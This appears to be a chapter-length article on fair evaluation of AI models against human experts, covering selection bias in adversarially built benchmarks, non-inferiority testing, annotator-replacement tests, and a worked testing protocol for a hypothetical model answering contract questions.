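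The researchers then trained a stronger model, partly on the new statements, and had writers try to fool it. They repeated this step once, for three rounds in all. The first-round test contained only statements that the original model, a version of BERT, had got wrong, so its score on that test was necessarily 0%. Other models scored above zero on the same statements, but they weren't necessarily better in general.

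Dynabench, a website that Facebook researchers launched in 2020, turned this method into a continuing service. Visitors could try to fool a model on inference, reading questions, sentiment or hate speech, and saw its answer immediately. The site also tracked the share of attempts that produced a confirmed error. That share depends on the visitors' skill and determination, but it accounts for failed attempts to fool the model, which a list of errors omits.

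Later benchmarks filtered their questions in a similar way. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, rejected any question that an AI could answer at the time (University of Sydney, 2026). When the exam appeared in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and OpenAI's o1 scored 8%. The filtering made low first scores inevitable, so they couldn't show how much expert knowledge in general the models lacked.

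The latest search is for easy, everyday questions that current models still get wrong. Google DeepMind, together with Humanity's First Exam, opened a public contest for such questions on 24 November 2026, and anyone can submit them until 15 December. Rojas reports that the prizes are $50,000 worth of merchandise from Kaggle, Google's platform for data science contests, and that winning questions should help shape later versions of the exam.

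Thousands of people in an open contest will think of questions that a small research team wouldn't. But the contest rewards them only for finding failures. Someone who tries 300 questions and finds that the model answers them all correctly has nothing to submit, even though they have learned something useful about the model.

### Selection bias in numbers

A question chosen for a collection because a model failed it once will usually look harder for that model than it is. Some of these failures happen by chance and may not recur when the model is tested again.

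Imagine a pool of 1,000 questions. Model X has a genuine weakness on 20 of them and fails each of those 80% of the time. It fails each of the other 980 questions 2% of the time. A tester asks every question once and keeps those that Model X gets wrong. On average, the tester keeps 16 of the 20 questions and 19.6 of the other 980, or 35.6 in all.

Model X failed 100% of these questions on the run used to select them. If the tester runs them again, the model will fail about 13 of the 35.6, or 37%. Over the whole pool, it fails only 3.6%. All three figures are correct, but a headline reporting the 100% figure would badly mislead anyone who wanted to know the failure rate for the whole pool.

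A second model, Model Y, came out after the selection. It has the same failure rates as Model X, but its 20 weak questions may be different ones.

| Model | All 1,000 questions | Kept questions, new run |
|---|---|---|
| Model X, which the tester used for selection | 3.6% | 37% |
| Model Y, if it shares half of X's weaknesses | 3.6% | 20% |
| Model Y, if it shares none of them | 3.6% | 3% |

A reader who saw only the last column would conclude that models had improved enormously, when nothing had changed except which model the tester used to choose the questions. The general rule is short. If Model X fails question i at rate e_i and another model fails it at rate f_i, then their expected failure rates on questions kept after one failure by X are approximately

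Model X: Σ e_i² / Σ e_i

other model: Σ e_i · f_i / Σ e_i

Adversarial selection gives more weight to the questions that Model X often fails. The other model's score falls only to the extent that it fails the same questions.

Humanity's First Exam has a milder version of this problem. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question if it produced at least one error in 20 runs, four by each of five models. A question that every model gets wrong 1% of the time would pass that filter 18% of the time, and one with a 5% error rate would pass 64% of the time. Many seed questions may therefore have qualified because of a single error. The published scores come from later runs, which avoids the most extreme bias, but the selection still affects models differently because the filter used runs from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 but not from GPT-6.2 Astra, the top scorer.

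The size of this effect on the ranking is unknown. Astra is also the newer model and does well on other tests, so it would probably lead GPT-5.5 anyway. The researchers could check by scoring GPT-5.5 only on seeds that at least one of the other four models had failed. Those seeds would have qualified without GPT-5.5, so its chance failures would no longer affect which seeds were chosen.

Adversarial tests that keep only questions people answer correctly are biased against the model. Suppose a person and a model each get a random 5% of 10,000 questions wrong, independently of each other. The person will be right and the model wrong on about 475 questions. A tester who publishes only these can report 100% for the person and 0% for the model, even though the two are equally accurate. The tester would not have looked for the roughly 475 questions in the same pool that the model got right and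 the person got wrong.

### Making the search fair

The simplest remedy is to discard the run in which the failure appeared and test the question again. Ten new attempts would be plenty in the example above. Model X would fail at least five of them 99% of the time on a question from its weak group, but less than one time in a million on a question where it merely slips. The tester should choose the number of attempts and the wordings beforehand, or the new runs can become another round of selection.

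A confirmed failure on one question doesn't show how far the weakness extends. If Model X keeps failing a question about a lease with two conflicting rent dates, the tester can ask someone to write 20 more questions about conflicting dates without trying them on any model. The tester then includes all 20 in the test, even those that turn out to be easy. The score on these questions estimates how well the model handles that kind of task, which is what a claim about every task concerns.

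People have to answer the same new questions as the model, and they should not be the people whose answers helped select the original question. Twenty correct answers from twenty people are enough to show that people outperform a model that nearly always fails, but not one that succeeds 85% of the time, because that result is still compatible with a human error rate of 14%.

A parallel search would look for questions that people fail and models pass. The chair-and-coat problem is an obvious place to start because it has a tempting wrong answer. This search should have the same number of hours and the same pool of material as the search for model failures. If both searches find the same number of questions, the collection offers no evidence that people are better overall. Model failures that recur in new runs would still be counterexamples to the every-task claim, however well the model does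 on other tasks.

Comparing models requires a separate search for each model's failures, with the same budget. A collection of an older model's failures can show whether a newer model has the same weaknesses, but it can't reveal new ones, which may involve questions that the tester discarded because the older model answered them correctly.

Whatever the search finds, the tester should publish how many questions the searchers tried, how often they ran the model, and what they knew about its weaknesses. Five confirmed failures mean that the searchers succeeded 2.5% of the time if they made 200 attempts, but only 0.025% of the time if they made 20,000. Either result refutes the every-task claim if the failures meet the definition, but an office deciding whether to use the model would draw very different conclusions from the two rates. This difference will matter more as testers use language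 models to write candidate questions, because a program can try 20,000 in an afternoon.

The effort put into a search matters just as much when it finds no failures. If a model answers 300 randomly drawn questions without a mistake, the tester can be 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of questions from that source, because a model with a 1% failure rate would answer all 300 correctly only 4.9% of the time. Three hundred questions from specialists who know where models tend to go wrong would be a harder test, but they are not a random sample, so the same calculation wouldn't give a failure rate for ordinary use.

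## Statistical tests and a complete testing protocol

In 2018 Microsoft declared its translation system equal to human translators because it had found no statistically significant difference between them. Medical researchers have often made the same inference. Greene and colleagues reviewed 88 medical reports from 1992 to 1996 that investigated or concluded equivalence, according to *Evaluating rural health outcomes*. In 67% of the reports, researchers claimed equivalence after an ordinary test found no significant difference. They used a test designed to show equivalence in only 23%.

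### Why a missing difference doesn't show equality

The p-value in an ordinary significance test is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two sides are equal. A small p-value is evidence that the two sides differ. Halsey (2025) reminds biologists in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* that a large p-value isn't evidence that they are equal. The study may have been too small to detect a real difference.

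Suppose solicitors answer 85% of questions about leases correctly and a model answers 83%. The table shows what a tester could conclude from these scores in studies of different sizes, if all answers are independent. The shortfall is the human score minus the model's score.

| Answers per side | 95% interval for the shortfall, in points | Ordinary test | Test with a 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
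| 200 | −5.2 to 9.2 | No significant difference | Inconclusive |
| 2,000 | −0.3 to 4.3 | No significant difference | Less than 5 points worse |
| 5,000 | 0.6 to 3.4 | Model significantly worse | Less than 5 points worse |

With 200 answers, the ordinary test finds no significant difference, although the data are compatible with a model that is nine points worse. If this result counted as parity, a company could improve its chances of claiming parity by running a smaller study, because smaller studies are more likely to miss a real difference.

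A non-inferiority test removes that incentive. The tester starts by assuming that the model is worse than people by at least a margin δ, and has to collect enough evidence to reject this assumption:

assumption to reject: p_H − p_M ≥ δ

claim to establish: p_H − p_M < δ

where p_H and p_M are the true accuracies of people and the model. FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), guidance from the American drug regulator, recommends fixing the margin in advance and comparing it with the upper end of the 95% interval for the shortfall. If the upper end is below the margin, the test is passed. This corresponds to a one-sided α of 0.025, meaning that a model exactly δ worse than people would pass 2.5% of the time.

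In the last row of the table, the model is worse than the solicitors, but the difference is smaller than the tester decided would matter. These two findings are compatible, and an honest report would include both.

In the first row, the tester can't tell whether the model is close enough. Axelsson (2025) notes in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* that researchers fairly often present such inconclusive results as if they supported non-inferiority.

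### Choosing the margin

The choice of margin can decide whether two systems count as equivalent. *Humains-Junior* (2025) compared a small language model with GPT-4o on the same 500 questions and found a difference of 0.8 points in GPT-4o's favour. The 90% interval, which is standard for equivalence tests, ran from −2.5 to 4.1 points, so the two models counted as equivalent with a margin of 5 points but not 3.

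EMA, the European medicines regulator, advises that no rule can set the non-inferiority margin for every situation. *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials* found a median margin of 8 percentage points among the 58 trials that used a difference between proportions. *SIFTING* (2026) tests whether a system can replace one of the human readers who stage lung tumours from written reports, and it allows a loss of only 0.5% in agreement between readers.

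Axelsson suggests setting the margin by asking how much worse the new treatment could be and still be acceptable, given its benefits. A tenant might accept one extra wrong answer in 20 to get an answer in two minutes. The same tenant might want a much smaller margin for notice dates, because missing one could mean paying rent for several more years. The margin should also be consistent with how people treat differences elsewhere. For example, a company that advertises a 2-point lead over a rival's model can't reasonably dismiss a 5-point shortfall against people.

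Even with a sensible margin, a test is unreliable if the people in it performed badly. The FDA guidance warns that similar results for two drugs may mean that both worked or that neither did. Likewise, a model may match solicitors only because they were hurried or because anyone could answer the questions. One check is to give some of the questions to first-year law students. If the solicitors don't clearly beat the students, matching the solicitors is poor evidence of professional skill.

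### How many answers the test needs

Sealed Envelope's *Power (sample size) calculators*, a set of tools for planning medical trials, gives the number of independent answers that each side needs:

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p_H(1 − p_H) + p_M(1 − p_M)] / (p_H − p_M − δ)²

Here z_α is 1.96 for a one-sided α of 0.025. The value of z_β depends on the power, which is the chance that the test succeeds when the true accuracies are the ones assumed. For 80% power, z_β is 0.84. If both sides are right 85% of the time and the margin is 5 points, the calculation is

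n = 7.85 × 0.255 / 0.0025 ≈ 801

The next table shows how this number changes with the assumptions.

| People's accuracy | Model's accuracy | Margin | Power | Answers per side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 85% | 5 points | 80% | 801 |
| 85% | 85% | 5 points | 90% | 1,072 |
| 85% | 85% | 3 points | 80% | 2,224 |
| 85% | 87% | 5 points | 80% | 386 |
| 85% | 83% | 5 points | 80% | 2,343 |

A model that is slightly better than people is much easier to test than one that is slightly worse. Schumi and Wittes (2011), in *Through the looking glass*, make the same point about new drugs. The time people need to answer the questions soon becomes the main obstacle. At three hours per lease question, solicitors would need about 2,400 hours to produce 801 answers, and the 3-point margin in the earlier claim about Model X would raise this to almost 6,700 hours.

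Testing the model and people on the same questions reduces the number needed, because an unusually hard set lowers both scores. When the two sides are equally accurate and their results on each question have correlation r, the number of questions needed is multiplied by 1 − r. With r = 0.3, the test needs 561 shared questions instead of 801 separate ones per side. The tester then has to analyse the difference on each question, since comparing the two totals as if they were unrelated would lose this advantage.

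Collecting many answers from each person, by contrast, increases the number of answers needed, for the same reason that SimpleBench's nine-person baseline was so uncertain. If each solicitor answers 20 questions and two answers from the same solicitor have a correlation of 0.05, about 1,560 answers from 78 solicitors are equivalent to 801 independent ones.

Repeated runs of a model on one question aren't independent either. *Stateful CARS* (2026), a study of AI agents that must obey fixed policies, had 90 pairs of runs but only 15 tasks. Treating tasks as independent units widened the interval for the main comparison, and in four of six variants the interval was too wide to meet a 10-point margin. The study reports those four results as a lack of evidence, not as a sign of harm.

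### A test on the pronoun "they"

*Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026) applied a non-inferiority test to a bounded text task. The task was to decide whether "they" in a Reddit comment referred to a group, an unspecified person or one specific person. Seventy-three people labelled 48 comments each, while more than 40 model-prompt combinations labelled the whole set. Both the people and the models could sometimes look up the surrounding discussion.

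The best model, Kimi K3, was right 94.5% of the time. How far ahead of people that puts it depends on the human baseline.

| Human baseline | Accuracy | Kimi K3's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers who said they had expertise in English | 68.5% | 26.0 |
| Online workers without such expertise | 69.0% | 25.5 |
| 20 participants selected for good performance | 78.5% | 16.0 |
| Local students who did well in linguistics | 80.8% | 13.7 |
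| Majority vote of 48 participants with stated or known expertise | 86.2% | 8.3 |
| Best individual | 95.7% | −1.2 |

The non-inferiority test covered only the rarest use, where "they" means one specific person. Hartmann set a margin of 2 points and compared the best model with the 20 selected participants. The p-value was 0.037, so the model passed at the paper's threshold of 0.05 but would fail at the FDA's threshold of 0.025.

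Choosing the best of more than 40 combinations on the same comments also favours the model, because the top score is probably partly due to luck. Selecting the people partly by their accuracy favours them in the same way. A cleaner design would choose the model and the people on one set of comments and compare them on another. The large leads over ordinary participants would probably remain, but the result for the rare use might not.

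### Comparing a model with a panel

Hartmann could mark answers as right or wrong, but for many text tasks, such as judging whether a contract clause is unusually harsh, the only standard is what competent people think. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a test for these cases in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. The alternative annotator test, or alt-test, is meant to establish whether a model can replace an annotator, a person who labels texts. It needs at least three annotators, who usually label the same 50 to 100 items.

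Imagine that three solicitors and a model label 100 clauses as standard, negotiable or unacceptable.

1. The tester leaves out one solicitor, Anna, and uses the other two as the standard.
2. For each clause, the tester counts how many of the other two agree with Anna and how many agree with the model. Suppose the model has more agreement on 12 clauses, Anna has more on 15, and they tie on 73.
3. Ties count for both. The model is therefore at least as good as Anna on 85% of clauses, and Anna is at least as good as the model on 88%. These are their advantage probabilities.
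4. The tester checks whether Anna's lead of 3 points is significantly smaller than a margin ε, using a t-test on the differences for individual clauses.
5. The tester repeats these steps with each of the other solicitors left out, and corrects the p-values for the fact that there are three tests.
6. The winning rate is the share of solicitors for whom the model passes. If it is at least 0.5, the model passes the alt-test.

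In step 4, the test statistic is

t = (d − ε) / (s / √n)

where d is the person's average lead, s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of items. Here s is 0.52. With ε = 0.2, t is −3.3 and the p-value is below 0.001, so the model passes against Anna. With ε = 0.1, t is −1.3 and the p-value is about 0.09, so it fails on the same data.

The correction in step 5 is the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which limits the expected share of false passes among the passes. With three tests and a limit of 5%, the smallest p-value is compared with 0.009, the next with 0.018 and the largest with 0.027. The tester finds the largest p-value that meets its threshold, then counts that test and any with smaller p-values as passes. If the three p-values are 0.001, 0.015 and 0.040, the model passes against two of the three solicitors, so its winning rate is 0.67 and it passes overall.

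Calderon and colleagues recommend an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. The margin is largest for experts because they are the most expensive to hire. That makes sense when deciding whether to hire another annotator, but cost is irrelevant to a claim about ability. When they tried different values on ten datasets, nearly all models failed with ε below 0.05 and nearly all passed with ε above 0.3.

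A modest number of items is enough only because these margins are wide. With ε = 0.05, the test in the example would need about 670 clauses to give a model exactly as good as Anna an 80% chance of passing against her, even before the correction.

The choice of annotators matters as much as the margin. A model can easily pass against a careless panel, so Calderon and colleagues ask testers to report how well the annotators agreed with one another. The test also measures only agreement with the panel, so a model's score falls if it flags a trap that all three solicitors missed.

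### A test without a shared panel

The alt-test requires the same annotators to label every item. This is often impractical with long contracts, where each solicitor may have time for only a few. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Each item still needs at least three human labels, but different people can label different items.

The test is a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data many times. In each round, a program draws a sample of items from the original set, with repeats allowed, and picks three human labels for each. It then makes a second version in which the model's label replaces one of the three. It measures agreement in both versions with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

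Let R_h be the agreement among people and R_m the agreement once the model has replaced one of them. With panels of three, the allowed loss is

ε = 0.1 × (1 − R_h)

If people's agreement is 0.60, the margin is 0.04, so agreement may fall to 0.56. The model passes if R_m − R_h + ε is above zero in at least about 95% of the rounds.

Omar and colleagues first tried the test on simulated annotators whose accuracy they controlled. With 100 items, 88% of the simulated models that were more accurate than the simulated people passed, as did fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. They then tested 18 models on 20 real datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. When each model used its best prompt, the number rose to 95, though some of that rise may be luck, since trying up to five prompts gives a model several chances to pass.

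The result depended mainly on the task. All 11 models that handled text passed on a set of restaurant reviews, but none passed on a set about loneliness. On that set, agreement among people was 0.90, and replacing one person with a model reduced it to 0.61 or lower. The models included Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra but not the strongest ones of late 2026.

Passing the test is weak evidence when people barely agree with each other, because the margin grows as agreement falls. In the simulations, a model that labelled at random began to pass once human agreement dropped below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2.

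The test also can't detect mistakes that the model shares with people. If most solicitors misread a common type of indemnity clause and the model learned the same misreading from their writing, its answers will match those of most of the panel. Finding such errors requires an answer key from outside the panel, such as a court's ruling on the clause.

A model can agree well with annotators on average and still disagree with a smaller group of them. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed against the whole pool of annotators, but only one passed against all 13 demographic groups. The other three failed against the Latinx annotators. For contracts, a tester might check a model's agreement with tenants' solicitors and landlords' solicitors separately.

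### Claims about every type of task

An every-task claim requires a separate test for each type. Suppose a model is exactly as good as people on ten types of task, and each test has 80% power. If the tests are independent, the chance that the model passes all ten is

0.8^10 = 0.107

or about 11%. To have an 80% chance of passing all ten, each test needs about 98% power. With 85% accuracy and a 5-point margin, that means about 1,600 answers per side for each type, or 16,000 in all. A wider margin for individual types is often the only affordable choice. A margin of 10 points would reduce the total to about 4,000.

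The tester doesn't need a stricter threshold for each test, because the claim succeeds only if the model passes every test. A model that falls short by the full margin on one type has at most a 2.5% chance of passing that test, however well it does on the others. But one failed test doesn't prove a weakness, because the result may only be inconclusive. Even if the tester also requires a significant difference in people's favour, a model that equals people on all ten types would seem worse on at least one about 22% of the time. An apparent weakness therefore needs a second test on new questions.

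Testing each quality separately is still worthwhile. One of Calderon and colleagues' datasets contains ratings of chatbot replies to queer teenagers on ten qualities. Every model passed the alt-test on sensitivity but failed it on four other qualities.

For tasks where people almost never fail, the tester may prefer to put an upper limit on the model's failure rate. If a model makes no mistakes on n randomly drawn tasks, the 95% upper limit is

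1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

*Missing data as data* credits this rule of three to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. With no mistakes on 300 tasks, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1%, and a single mistake would raise it to 1.6%. If the tasks are spread evenly over ten types, the limit for any one type is nearly 10%, because each type has only 30 tasks. The rule applies only to random samples, so it can't be used to limit the failure rate for questions from an adversarial search.

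### A protocol for questions about contracts

The following protocol combines these methods to test the imaginary Model X. It covers design, implementation, execution and documentation, the four stages in RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025). The tester publishes the whole plan, including the analysis, before anyone answers a question.

#### The written claim

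> On questions about English commercial contracts of at most 30,000 words, Model X's accuracy is less than 5 percentage points below the average accuracy of solicitors with three to eight years' experience of such contracts. The four types of question count equally. On each type, Model X's accuracy is less than 10 points below the solicitors' average.

The types are finding the clause that governs a point, following a defined term, working out a date, and recognising that the contract doesn't cover the point. The plan also specifies the model version (1 October 2026) and the month of the test (February 2027). Contracts of this length fit easily in the context window.

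#### Tasks

The tester randomly selects 250 unpublished contracts from those that 40 law firms handled in the past year, with the clients' permission and the names removed. Specialists write one question of each type for every contract, 1,000 in total, without trying any of them on a model.

Two other specialists answer each question independently, and a third settles disagreements. After the test, they recheck every question on which the model or a solicitor disagreed with the official answer, plus a random 10% of the rest, without knowing who gave which answer.

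#### People and conditions

The tester invites solicitors at random from the firms' lists until 50 have agreed, pays them their normal professional rate, and reports how many refused or dropped out. Each solicitor gets five contracts and has three hours to read each one and answer its four questions, for a total of 750 hours of work. Grouping the questions by contract takes far less time than asking them separately, because a solicitor reads each contract only once.

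The test of the average has about 82% power if people and the model are both right 85% of the time, two answers from the same solicitor have a correlation of 0.05, and human and model results on the same question have a correlation of 0.3. Each test of a single type has about 94% power, so the chance of passing all four is about 77%. That chance would be only 3% with a 5-point margin for each type. A small pilot should check these assumptions.

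Solicitors and the model receive the same instructions, contract and questions. Solicitors have a searchable copy of the contract, paper for notes and no outside sources. The model uses its highest reasoning setting and no tools. The tester may spend 40 hours improving the prompt on 50 practice questions. The solicitors practise on ten of those 50 and see the correct answers. An assistant puts all the test answers into the same plain format, and two examiners then mark every answer without knowing whether a person or the model wrote it.

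Ten first-year law students also answer the questions on 50 of the contracts. If the solicitors don't clearly outperform them on those contracts, the tester reports that the test couldn't measure professional skill, whatever the model scored.

#### Repeated runs

The model answers every question four times, with a different wording of the instructions each time. The main score is the average over the four runs. The report also gives pass^4, the share of questions that the model answers correctly in all four runs. The tester calculates confidence intervals by resampling whole solicitors and whole contracts, to avoid treating the 4,000 model answers as independent.

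#### The adversarial phase

After the main test, 20 specialists each spend ten hours looking for questions about new contracts that the model gets wrong. Another 20 spend the same time looking for questions that solicitors get wrong. To avoid selection bias, the tester discards the run that revealed a failure and asks the question ten more times in new wordings.

For each failure that recurs in at least five of the ten attempts, a specialist writes 20 new questions of the same kind, and the model and a new group of solicitors answer them all. The weakness counts as confirmed if the whole 95% interval for the model's shortfall is above 10 percentage points. Twenty questions are enough to confirm only a large gap, such as solicitors scoring 90% and the model 50%. The main average excludes these results.

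#### The decision rule

The table shows what the tester may claim about the average, depending on the 95% interval for the shortfall.

| Interval for the shortfall | What the tester may claim |
|---|---|
| Entirely below 0 | Model X is more accurate than these solicitors on average |
| Includes 0, and the upper end is below 5 | Model X is less than 5 points worse on average, and may be equal or better |
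| Entirely between 0 and 5 | Model X is worse on average, but by less than 5 points |
| Includes 5 | The test is inconclusive, and neither success nor failure may be claimed |
| Entirely above 5 | Model X is more than 5 points worse on average |

The tester may make the full written claim if the average passes and all four types pass with the 10-point margin. If the average passes but a type doesn't, the tester may claim only the average result and must name that type alongside it. For example, the tester could write, "Model X matches solicitors on contract questions, except that the test was inconclusive on dates."

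The result for the four types came from a random sample, so a confirmed weakness from the adversarial phase doesn't cancel it. But such a weakness does rule out any claim that the model can answer whatever these solicitors can answer about a contract. If the specialists confirm no weakness, the tester may report that 20 specialists found none in 200 hours, but may not give a failure rate. No outcome supports a claim about drafting contracts, negotiating them or advising a client over several months.

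#### The report and the expiry date

The report gives the scores for each question type, solicitor and run, so that a firm can weight them to match its own mix of questions. It includes the prompts, the instructions, all departures from the plan and the number of questions the searchers tried. It also follows Wei and colleagues' checklist for human baselines. The tester publishes 100 questions as examples and keeps the rest private.

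The claim expires after 12 months, or as soon as the developer changes the model, its standing instructions or its harness. A finding that Model X is worse than solicitors likewise applies only to the version tested.

Renewing the claim requires new contracts and a new comparison with people. A cheaper test, showing only that each new model is less than 5 points worse than the last, could let small losses add up. Axelsson describes the same danger in medicine, where each new treatment may be slightly worse than the one before it and still pass. After three such renewals, a model could be almost 20 points worse than the solicitors and still be described as matching them.
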